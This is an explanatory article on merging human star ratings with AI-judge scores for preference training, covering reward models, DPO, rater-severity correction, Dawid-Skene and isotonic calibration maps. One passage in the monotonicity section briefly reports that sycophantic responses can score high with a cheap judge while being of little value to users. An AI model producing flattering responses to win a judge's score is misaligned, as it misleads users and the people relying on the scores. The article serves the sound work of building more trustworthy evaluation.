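# Combining human ratings and AI-judge scores into one calibrated training target

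## What the two kinds of label are and why they are combined

After a language model's main training, developers train it further so that people prefer its responses. This stage uses preference data, which records how good a response was or which of two responses was better. The data can come from people, for instance as star ratings on a short ordered scale such as 1 to 5, or from an AI judge, a language model prompted to score a response or pick the better of two. Many teams now have a few human ratings and many judge scores. To train on all of them, they have to combine them into one target, which is a single number for each response or a single probability for each pair.

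### How preference labels train a model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the sequence that much later work adapts. They hired 40 contractors to write example responses and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how good people would find the response. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

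Someone who compares responses A and B gives a choice, not a reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. To fit a reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over all pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

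The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons fix the order and spacing of responses but not their level. A star rating carries a level, since two stars mean a poor response whatever it is compared with. Developers can fit a model to ratings directly by minimizing squared error. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this in *Constitutional AI* with a 0-to-4 scale of harmfulness, though they used the fitted model to measure their systems, not to train them. Developers can also derive pairs from ratings by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from ratings disagree significantly with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

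The reinforcement step maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards kinds of response on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in r_A − r_B, so the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the policy's own probabilities and the starting model's. Developers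 can therefore train the policy on pairs with an ordinary classification loss, which means that every label, right or wrong, affects the policy directly.

### What each source offers

The advantage of human ratings over judge scores is that they come from the people whose preferences are the target. However, Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model to a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

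Human ratings are also expensive, and more so for harder tasks. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), professionals spent 242 hours on 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. Their time was valued at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. Crowd labels cost far less, and AI-judge labels cost less still. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with an AI, at 2023 prices. For a hate-speech labelling task, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 for a human label and $0.001 for one from GPT-5.2. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, give another reason to use a judge, which is that people have trouble evaluating output on tasks where AI systems surpass them.

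Human raters also disagree with one another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons between summaries. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and about 80% of the easiest, and reached about 95% only after discussing the comparisons. Using several labelers averages out some of the disagreement. The majority view of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

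To get a score from an AI judge, Lee and colleagues prompted a model to rate a response from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. The result is repeatable and fine-grained, but it has no fixed relation to the human star ratings. A judge's 7 out of 10 might correspond to three stars or to four, and the gap between 7 and 8 need not equal the gap between 3 and 4.

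More seriously, AI judges err in consistent directions, for instance by favouring longer answers or the answer shown first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, with each pair shown in both orders, and still found systematic differences from human preferences after removing the effect of order. The errors also vary with the data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that citations influence human and AI judges similarly in some data, while in other data the AI judges may respond to superficial features such as the year of a cited work.

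### Noise and bias

Noise is error that averages out over many labels, and bias is error that does not, so they need different remedies. Suppose the people whose taste is the target would give a certain long response 4 stars on average.

- Noise: three raters give it 3, 5 and 4 stars, and their average is 4.
- Bias: a judge that overrates long responses puts it at 4.5, and so does the average of a thousand such judgments.

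For k labels with the same bias b and independent noise of standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²/k. For example, suppose a human rater has b = 0 and s = 1, and a judge whose scores are already on the star scale has b = 0.5 and s = 0.5. With one label each, the judge has the lower expected squared error, 0.50 against 1.00. With five labels each, the human ratings have the lower error, 0.20 against 0.30. The judge's error never falls below 0.25, however many scores the team collects. People usually test judges by comparing single labels, which in this example would favor the judge even though the average of five human ratings is more accurate than the average of five judge scores.

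Human ratings have biases too. Bai and colleagues warn that workers may each have their own biases in using a 0-to-4 scale. But strict and lenient raters can offset each other, and a team can hire more raters, whereas a single AI judge has the same bias on every response.

Human ratings and AI-judge scores are combined because each can make up for what the other lacks. Cai and colleagues quantify this for the problem of scoring N items from n human comparisons. Using the human comparisons alone gives an expected excess loss of about (N − 1)/(2n), since N − 1 separate scores must be estimated. If AI judges supply the pattern of scores and the human comparisons are used only to fit d coefficients that adjust it, the excess loss is about Δ + d/(2n), where Δ is the part of human preference that no such adjustment can reproduce. In an illustrative case with 21 items, one coefficient and Δ = 0.01,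 the judge-based estimate has the lower expected loss below 950 human comparisons and the higher loss above that. Reliance on a judge should therefore shrink as human labels accumulate.

### History: AI feedback in 2022 and 2023

Researchers have combined human and AI labels since at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness. A language model produced the AI labels by choosing the better of two responses under a written principle, such as which response was less harmful. Because the two sources labeled different qualities, the researchers did not have to reconcile a human label with an AI label for the same response.

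That work already used soft preference labels, which are probabilities such as 0.7 rather than a yes or no. They gave much better results than hard labels, which the paper explains by the probabilities being fairly well calibrated. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were almost 0 or 1, and the team got better behaviour by restricting them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

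In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on AI labels alone. The labels were soft, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other, and were averaged over both orders of presentation. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training a reward model on human and AI labels together brought no gain over human labels alone. The combined policy beat the starting model 71% of the time and the human-only policy beat it 74% of the time, again not a statistically significant difference. Lee and colleagues suggested that a mixture with far more AI labels than human ones might do better.

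### What current practice adds

Later results suggest that human labels add something that a larger volume of data alone does not. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, using human "gold" labels to guide AI "silver" ones. In a controlled test on one round of the process, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 point, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the judges alone, so human labels can improve AI labels as well as supplement them. The team used only comparisons. They considered scores for single responses more effective but saw no practical way to hold people and models to the same standard. A calibration map, a function that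 converts judge scores to the human scale, is an attempt to create that standard after the labels have been collected.

Developers have also stopped counting every label equally. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human comparisons to many AI ones does not in general correct the AI bias and may reinforce it. They estimate the bias from pairs that have both human and AI labels and subtract it from the training loss. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, where mixing 45,000 human and 110,000 AI labels without weights did no better than using the human labels alone. After they learned a weight for each example, the mixture did better than either source alone.

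### A running example

A hypothetical team has 1,000 items that people have rated from 1 to 5 stars and 100,000 items that an AI judge has scored from 0 to 10, where each item is one response to one prompt. The few items in both groups form the anchor set. If the team linearly rescaled the judge scores to stars and pooled all the labels, about 99% of them would come from the judge, and the trained model would mostly learn to reproduce the judge's scores.

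Every item is in one of three states.

| State of the item | Star rating | Judge score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | yes | no | The star rating is the target |
| Judge only | no | yes | The judge score becomes a target after conversion to the star scale |
| Both (anchor set) | yes | yes | The team fits the conversion here, then combines the two values |

From raw labels to a trained model, the team's work runs in this order:

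1. Put the human ratings on a sound scale, allowing for strict and lenient raters.
2. Fit the calibration map on the anchor set, often by isotonic regression, the least-squares fit among functions that never decrease.
3. Pass all judge scores through the map. Each becomes a calibrated judge score, the average star rating expected at that score.
4. Where an item has both labels, average them according to their reliability. The result is the blended target.
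5. Give each training example a loss weight, so that less reliable labels move the model less.
6. Build the training loss, either on the targets themselves or on soft preference labels derived from pairs of them.
7. Correct the loss for judge bias that the map and the weights have left in place.
8. Train the reward model or the policy, and check it against a trusted set of high-quality human labels held back from training.

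The seventh step is still needed even with a good map. The map uses only the score, so it can correct a judge's general tendency to score too high but not a specific bias toward long responses. It can also lose accuracy as the data change. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that when a team then selects the most informative new comparisons, the mix of comparisons shifts, and judge bias can reappear even after calibration on trusted data.

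## Preparing the human ratings

Errors in the star ratings carry over into the calibration map. If strict raters saw most of the responses that the judge scored 8, the map will assign too few stars to a score of 8, and the team will repeat that mistake across 100,000 judge-scored items. The human ratings therefore need correcting before the team fits anything to them.

### Strict and lenient raters

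Raters differ in severity, so a strict rater gives the same responses lower scores than a lenient one does. Some also show centrality, the habit of using only the middle of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) points out that educational testing companies train large rater pools to limit such habits. AI developers often hire from crowdsourcing platforms, where the pools may be small and a few unusual raters can noticeably affect the labels.

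The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's offset. Suppose rater A averages 3.1 stars on a set of responses to which the whole pool gives 3.5. A's offset is −0.4, and subtracting it turns A's 3 into 3.4. The comparison has to use the same responses, because if A rated mostly the output of a weak model, the low average would reflect the responses and the correction would inflate them. When raters saw different but overlapping sets, the team can fit

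rating = response quality + rater offset + error

to all the ratings at once by least squares, with the offsets averaging zero. If two groups of raters have no response in common, directly or through other raters, no calculation can show whether one group was stricter or had worse material.

An offset estimated from a handful of ratings is unreliable, so applying only part of it is safer. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) multiplies each rater's deviation from the pool by τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true deviations across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. In the running example, one rating has an error variance of 0.8 stars squared, so V is roughly 0.8 divided by the number of ratings. If τ² is 0.2, the factor is 0.5 for a rater with four ratings and 0.91 for one with forty. An observed offset of −0.6 becomes −0.30 for the first and −0.55 for the second.

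Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, he fitted a line, with its own offset and slope, that predicted the person's scores from a reward model's output. A single line for everyone predicted held-out scores with a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinking them towards the average line reduced it to 23.3. Most of the benefit from shrinkage came from shrinking the offsets.

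### Unequal gaps between stars

Stars are ordered categories, and the step from 4 to 5 may take a larger improvement than the step from 3 to 4. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that one could relabel such a scale A to E and lose no information. The many-facet Rasch model, long used in educational testing, handles unequal steps and rater severity together. For a single quality dimension it is

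log [P(k stars) / P(k − 1 stars)] = θ − ρ − τ_k

where θ is the quality of the response, ρ the severity of the rater and τ_k the threshold between k − 1 and k stars.

With invented thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 2, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) gives responses of quality 0, 1, 2 and 3 an average of 3.31, 3.94, 4.40 and 4.71 stars, respectively. Equal steps in quality add 0.63, 0.46 and 0.31 stars. A rater one unit stricter gives an average of 3.31 instead of 3.94 at quality 1, and 4.40 instead of 4.71 at quality 3. The added severity lowers the average for the middling response by twice as many stars as for the excellent one, so subtracting a single offset corrects for severity only approximately, and it works worst near the ends of the scale.

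Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a version of the model to 7-point ratings that 15 people had given to summaries from 19 sources. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fit each source separately because a joint model was not estimable, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable. They call the result a proof of concept.

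The thresholds, which should rise from one category to the next, also show whether raters use every point of the scale as intended. In a hate-speech dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) analysed in *Rating the Raters*, the thresholds for a question about genocide were so problematic that the dataset's creators merged its five answers into two. High agreement between raters does not show that a scale works. The same analysis found disordered thresholds among nine AI raters on a question about violence, even though those raters agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement).

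Researchers have long disputed whether such ratings should be averaged. Syiem and Velloso cite evidence that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced can produce false findings, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. According to *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), linear and ordinal analyses tend to agree when ratings have little skew and few of them sit at either end of the scale. Ratings can vary widely in this respect within one dataset. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that in SummEval, a dataset of human-rated summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time for consistency and 88% for fluency, but 25% for coherence. A mean is therefore reasonable for coherence, but for fluency it mostly reflects how often people gave less than a 5.

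Using the mean can also be justified without assuming equal gaps between stars. A calibrated judge score is an expected average of star ratings, which has a clear meaning however people space the stars. The equal-gap assumption applies later, when a team trains a model to raise the average and so treats a move from 1 to 2 as worth the same as a move from 4 to 5. The team in the running example keeps means after checking that ratings do not pile up at 5 and that the Rasch model puts the responses in nearly the same order.

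### Measuring the noise

To estimate rating noise, the team needs several people to rate the same responses. It computes the sample variance of each response's severity-corrected ratings, with n − 1 in the denominator for n ratings, and then averages these variances. For example, five responses with ratings of 3-4-5, 4-4-5, 1-3-3, 2-2-3 and 2-3-4 have variances of 1, 0.33, 1.33, 0.33 and 1, which average 0.8. Five responses are far too few in practice. With three ratings each and roughly normal errors, the standard error of this estimate is 0.36 for five responses and 0.06 for 200.

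If errors are independent, the mean of k ratings has an error variance of 0.8/k. For three ratings, the variance is about 0.27, which corresponds to a typical error of about half a star.

The repeated ratings should come from different people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), when raters judged the similarity of the same two responses twice, their scores never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Agreement between different raters was much weaker, with an α of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The same-rater repeats alone would have made the ratings look nearly free of noise.

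### The limit on a judge's measured agreement

A judge that always gave the true average star rating would still have a mean squared error of 0.8 against single ratings and 0.27 against means of three, because those reference values contain that much noise. A team can estimate a judge's own error by subtracting this noise from its measured error.

Correlations have a similar limit. The reliability of a mean of k ratings is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses:

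reliability = σ²_quality / (σ²_quality + σ²_noise / k)

This is a form of the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) used this ceiling in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. If true quality in the running example had a variance of 1, the ceiling would be 0.75 against single ratings and 0.89 against means of three. The ceiling can be much lower for other kinds of ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which uses ratings of how safe a street looks to pedestrians, reports a ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

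It is easy to compare AI judges with people unfairly. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an AI judge correlated better with the mean of 16 experts than the experts did with one another. Part of that advantage arises because a mean of 16 ratings contains much less noise than one expert's rating. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by correlating each participant's ratings with the mean of all the others. A GPT-5 judge did better than 29 of 36 participants and was about as informative as the mean of two people chosen at random. Adding people to the panel helped substantially, while averaging several runs of the judge helped only a little.

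Human raters and AI judges can disagree even when the human ratings are reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the averaged ratings of nine annotators had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.996, so noise in the human ratings could explain almost none of the gap between people and judges.

### Choosing the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models all scored the same 150 items on each of three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Because the design was fully crossed, differences between scales could not come from who rated what. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, ranging from sentence similarity to open-ended questions. The study used an ICC for absolute agreement, which counts differences in raters' severity as error.

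| Scale | ICC, people's mean with models' mean | Average gap between the two means, share of range | ICC, mean of 12 people | ICC, mean of 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The human figures are higher than most projects will see because they describe a mean of 12 people; the equivalents for one person are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. Pooling also hides large differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the models' panel reached 0.969 for sentence similarity but only 0.573 for summaries, where the human panel reached 0.930. The 0–5 scale was also not the best for every task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, people and models agreed best on 0–10.

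For the running example, these results support giving human raters a short scale. They are weaker evidence against the judge's 0-to-10 scale, although it came last overall. Absolute agreement penalizes a judge for using the scale differently from people, but a calibration map removes much of that difference, and Li and colleagues did not measure agreement after calibration. They also allowed fractional scores on every scale, so they tested the numeric range, not the number of answer options. A team that doubts its judge scale can have the judge score the anchor set on two scales and see which predicts the star ratings better.

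### Estimating reliability without known answers

Severity does not capture every fault. One rater may be careful with bad responses and careless with good ones, and another may call every close pair a tie. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates such habits without knowing the right answers. Its premise is that each item has a hidden true label and each rater has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true label is t. The fitting alternates between labels and raters:

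1. Guess each item's true label, for instance from the shares of the votes.
2. Taking those guesses as fractional truths, count how often each rater gave each label for each true label. This gives the confusion matrices. Estimate how common each true label is in the same way.
3. For each item, multiply the frequency of each possible true label by every rater's probability of giving the label they gave. Rescale the products to sum to 1.
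4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three raters compare responses A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. The raters make errors independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B, so a majority vote would choose B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

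The method suits pairwise choices and yes-or-no checks better than star ratings. With five star levels, each rater's matrix has 20 free values, and the model ignores that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. The method also requires raters' errors to be independent given the true label. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models with shared training data violate this requirement, so a team that entered several AI judges as extra raters could mistake their common bias for accuracy. Some trusted labels help. *VGGSounder* (2025), which presents a dataset of labelled videos, held the true labels of a gold-standard subset fixed and started each annotator's matrix from that annotator's errors on the subset.

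*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applied this model to preference training. It used three labels (A better, tie, B better) and defined a rater's reliability as the average of the matrix's diagonal. Across the 227 annotators of 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset, average reliability was 0.646, where random guessing would give 0.33. Most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate, the same problem that shrinkage addresses for severity.

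Huang and colleagues then trained models on the inferred preferences, giving contested pairs less weight. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Weighting the pairs without the Dawid–Skene step gave 35.8%, and the Dawid–Skene step without the weighting gave 37.5%, so most of the gain came from better labels. That may be partly because the team dropped ties, whose share of the pairs rose from 12% to 29%. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO on the same data instead lowered the Arena-Hard score by about one point. The evidence from the study's other dataset, HelpSteer2, is weaker because the dataset doesn't identify raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record instead.

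### Checking raters directly

Another check, having an expert inspect a sample of each rater's work, is inefficient for preference ratings, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper models a rater who judges a share η of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Even a careful rater often disagrees with an expert, because many pairs are close and people's tastes differ. On three of four preference datasets, an inspector would need 100 to 500 samples per rater to separate careful from careless work with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions.

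Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and count how often they repeat their choice. Suppose that in each pair, 72% of people prefer the same response. Raters with η = 0.95 and η = 0.80 then agree with the expert 59.2% and 57.7% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect. If careful raters repeat their choice 95% of the time, these two raters repeat theirs on about 93% and 86% of pairs.

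Having raters repeat judgments catches carelessness but not consistent mistakes, such as always picking the longer response. It can also fail honest raters on close calls. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their judgments after three days, their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

### When raters really disagree

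The methods so far treat disagreement as error around one true value. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that when experts disagree about contested concepts, the disagreement itself can be meaningful. If half the raters give a response 5 stars and half give it 1, the mean is 3, the same as for a response that everyone rates 3. Dawid–Skene can make this worse by scoring raters with minority tastes as unreliable.

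Repeated ratings by the same people help to separate taste from carelessness. If the running example's raters had a variance of only 0.3 stars squared when they rated a response again, the other 0.5 of the 0.8 would come from lasting differences between people. Adding raters from the population whose preferences are the target would reduce that part, but collecting more ratings from the same three people would not. Suppose one group gives a response 4.5 stars and another gives it 2.5. A rater pool that is 80% the first group averages 4.1, but if the users are split evenly, the right average is 3.5. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not reduce this error of 0.6.

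Demographic labels may not capture these differences. Raj compared the PRISM raters' offsets and slopes with six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. However, this result is only about how people use the scale, and groups that use it the same way can still prefer different responses.

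It is safest to store every individual rating, with an anonymous rater identifier and any group information the rater agreed to give. A time stamp is also useful because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort labels. If a team must store less, the share of raters at each star level still shows whether raters were split, and group means with group sizes allow reweighting later. The later steps need at least the mean, the variance and the number of ratings, because a 3 from one person should count less than a 3 averaged over ten people.

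## Fitting an isotonic map from judge scores to stars

Once the human ratings are corrected, the team can work out what each judge score is worth in stars. Every response i in the anchor set has a judge score s_i and a star rating y_i. Isotonic regression finds the function f that minimizes

Σ (y_i − f(s_i))²

among all functions that never decrease. A higher judge score can therefore never receive fewer stars than a lower one. The method puts no other condition on the shape of f, so the curve can rise steeply between 7 and 8 and stay level between 5 and 6 if the ratings do.

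### The algorithm, step by step

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function by building up a list of blocks, each of which has a single fitted value:

1. Sort the anchors by judge score. Where several anchors share a score, replace them with their average rating and note how many there were.
2. Take the lowest score not yet used and make it a new block, with its rating as the block's value.
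3. If the new block's value is lower than that of the block to its left, merge the two and set the value to the average of all the ratings inside. Keep comparing leftwards until the values are in order.
4. Go back to step 2 until no scores remain.

Suppose the team in the running example starts with eight anchors, one at each judge score from 2 to 9, and each anchor's star rating is the mean of two people's ratings.

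| Judge score | Star rating | What the algorithm does | Block values so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Starts the first block | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | Starts a new block, since 2.5 is above 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | Merges scores 3 and 4, since 2.0 is below 2.5 | 1.5, 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.5 | Starts a new block | 1.5, 2.25, 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | Merges scores 5 and 6, since 3.0 is below 3.5 | 1.5, 2.25, 3.25 |
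| 7 | 2.5 | Merges scores 5, 6 and 7, since 2.5 is below 3.25 | 1.5, 2.25, 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | Starts a new block | 1.5, 2.25, 3.0, 4.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | Starts a new block | 1.5, 2.25, 3.0, 4.0, 4.5 |

The fitted values for scores 2 to 9 are 1.5, 2.25, 2.25, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 4.5. At score 7 the algorithm averages all three ratings in the block, (3.5 + 3.0 + 2.5)/3 = 3.0. Averaging 3.25, the mean of the first two ratings, with 2.5 would count the last rating too heavily and give 2.88.

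Scores 3 and 4 should be merged because their ratings, 2.5 and 2.0, are in the wrong order. Suppose the best fit gave score 3 a lower value than score 4. If the value at 3 were below 2.5, raising it slightly would reduce the error. Otherwise, the value at 4 would be above 2.5, and lowering it slightly would reduce the error. Either change keeps the values in order, so the best fit must give both scores the same value. The average of their ratings is the single value with the smallest squared error.

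When different numbers of people rated the anchors, the team can weight each squared error by the number of raters, and each merge then takes a weighted average. If six people had rated the response at score 4 and two the response at score 3, weights of 6 and 2 would put the block at 2.125 instead of 2.25. These weights somewhat overstate the value of extra raters, because responses with the same judge score also differ in true quality, and adding raters does not reduce that variation.

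### The average stays the same and the spread shrinks

The eight ratings and the eight fitted values both add up to 23.5, so both have a mean of 2.94. The two means always match, because each merge replaces some ratings with their average. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this property, which they call mean preservation, to estimate the average quality of a model's responses from judge scores and a small number of trusted labels. Because the means match, the map removes any general strictness or leniency of the judge, at least on the anchors.

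Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used isotonic maps in this way at a South African hospital. Three AI judges scored diagnoses on four criteria, each from 1 to 5, and were on average about one point stricter than the medical experts. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate map for each judge and criterion, which removed the average difference. A new judge, or a new prompt for the same judge, needs a new map.

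Calibration also narrowed the gap between the best and worst sources of diagnoses in the hospital's scores, from 29% in the raw scores to 13%. Bassett and colleagues say this happened because the maps raised the scores, but no score could go above 5, the top of the scale.

Isotonic regression reduces spread even without a ceiling, because averages vary less than the ratings that go into them. In the worked example, the variance falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The fall is larger when the judge is less informative, and if the judge's scores were unrelated to quality, the map would be nearly flat at the overall mean. A calibrated judge score of 4.5 is therefore stronger evidence of high quality than a single human rating of 4.5, which may be half a star too high because the rater was generous.

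### What monotonicity assumes and what flat stretches mean

Monotonicity here means assuming that the average human rating does not fall as the judge score rises. An individual response with a judge score of 6 may well be better than one with an 8.

Even the assumption that ratings never fall as judge scores rise can fail. Landesberg and Narayan give the example of sycophantic responses, which can score high with a cheap judge but be of little value to users. Suppose the worked example had a ninth anchor, with a judge score of 10 and a rating of 3.5. The algorithm would merge it with the 4.5 at score 9 and assign 4.0 to both. If people do rate the judge's 10s a full star below its 9s, the map now gives the 10s half a star too many and the 9s half a star too few, and the fitted curve doesn't show the drop.

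The flat stretch from 5 to 7 could hide something similar. It means the anchors give no evidence that a higher judge score goes with a better response in this range, not that the responses are equally good. The ratings there fall from 3.5 to 2.5, which could be a real decline or chance. With an error variance of 0.8 for a single rating, the difference between two means of two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.89 stars from rating noise alone, so a one-star drop is unremarkable. With 50 such anchors at each score, the standard deviation would be 0.13 stars, and a one-star drop would be strong evidence that higher judge scores go with worse responses in this range. The raw average at each score is worth plotting next to the fitted curve, which looks the same in both cases.

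If the true relationship is probably smooth, the team can use a variant called centered isotonic regression, which places each block's value at the middle of the block and draws straight lines between these points. Scores 5, 6 and 7 would then get 2.7, 3.0 and 3.5. This removes the flat stretches inside the range but no longer preserves the mean exactly (2.95 here instead of 2.94).

### Ties but no reversals

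Since f never decreases, a response with a higher judge score can't get a lower calibrated score, but it can get the same one. Responses with judge scores of 5, 6 or 7 all become 3.0, so the calibrated scores no longer show the judge's preference between a 5 and a 7. This matters when the team builds training pairs.

An isotonic map won't correct a judge's poor ranking of responses. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with 1-to-5 human ratings. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. They conclude that calibration corrects a judge's scale and the distribution of its scores but doesn't change how it ranks items.

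They add that this holds by construction for maps that never decrease. With isotonic regression it is only approximately true, since ties can change a rank correlation. In the worked example, the correlation rises from 0.84 to 0.94 because the map, which is fitted to the human ratings, ties the pairs that the judge had put in the wrong order. The judge's scores contain no new information about the responses. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, avoid ties by allowing only straight lines that slope upwards, which also limits overfitting.

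### Scores between and beyond the anchors

The least-squares criterion fixes f only at the scores that occur among the anchors. Any non-decreasing curve through the fitted points fits equally well, and the usual choice is to join the points with straight lines. This choice matters if the judge's scores can be fractional, for instance because the team takes a probability-weighted average of the judge's possible answers. A score of 4.5 then maps to 2.63 stars, halfway between the fitted values 2.25 and 3.0, and a score of 7.25 maps to 3.25 stars.

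Interpolation between anchors can't assign stars to judge scores outside the anchors' range, such as 0, 1 and 10 in the worked example. By default, scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* returns a missing value for these scores. It can also be set to raise an error or to "clip", which means using the value of the nearest anchor. Clipping would give 1.5 stars to scores of 0 and 1, and 4.5 stars to a score of 10. If monotonicity holds and the fit is right at 9, the true average at 10 is between 4.5 and 5, so clipping is off by at most half a star there. If the highest anchor instead had a judge score of 6 and a value of 3.0, clipping would give 3.0 stars to every higher score and could be off by as much as 2 stars, even if the fit at 6 were right.

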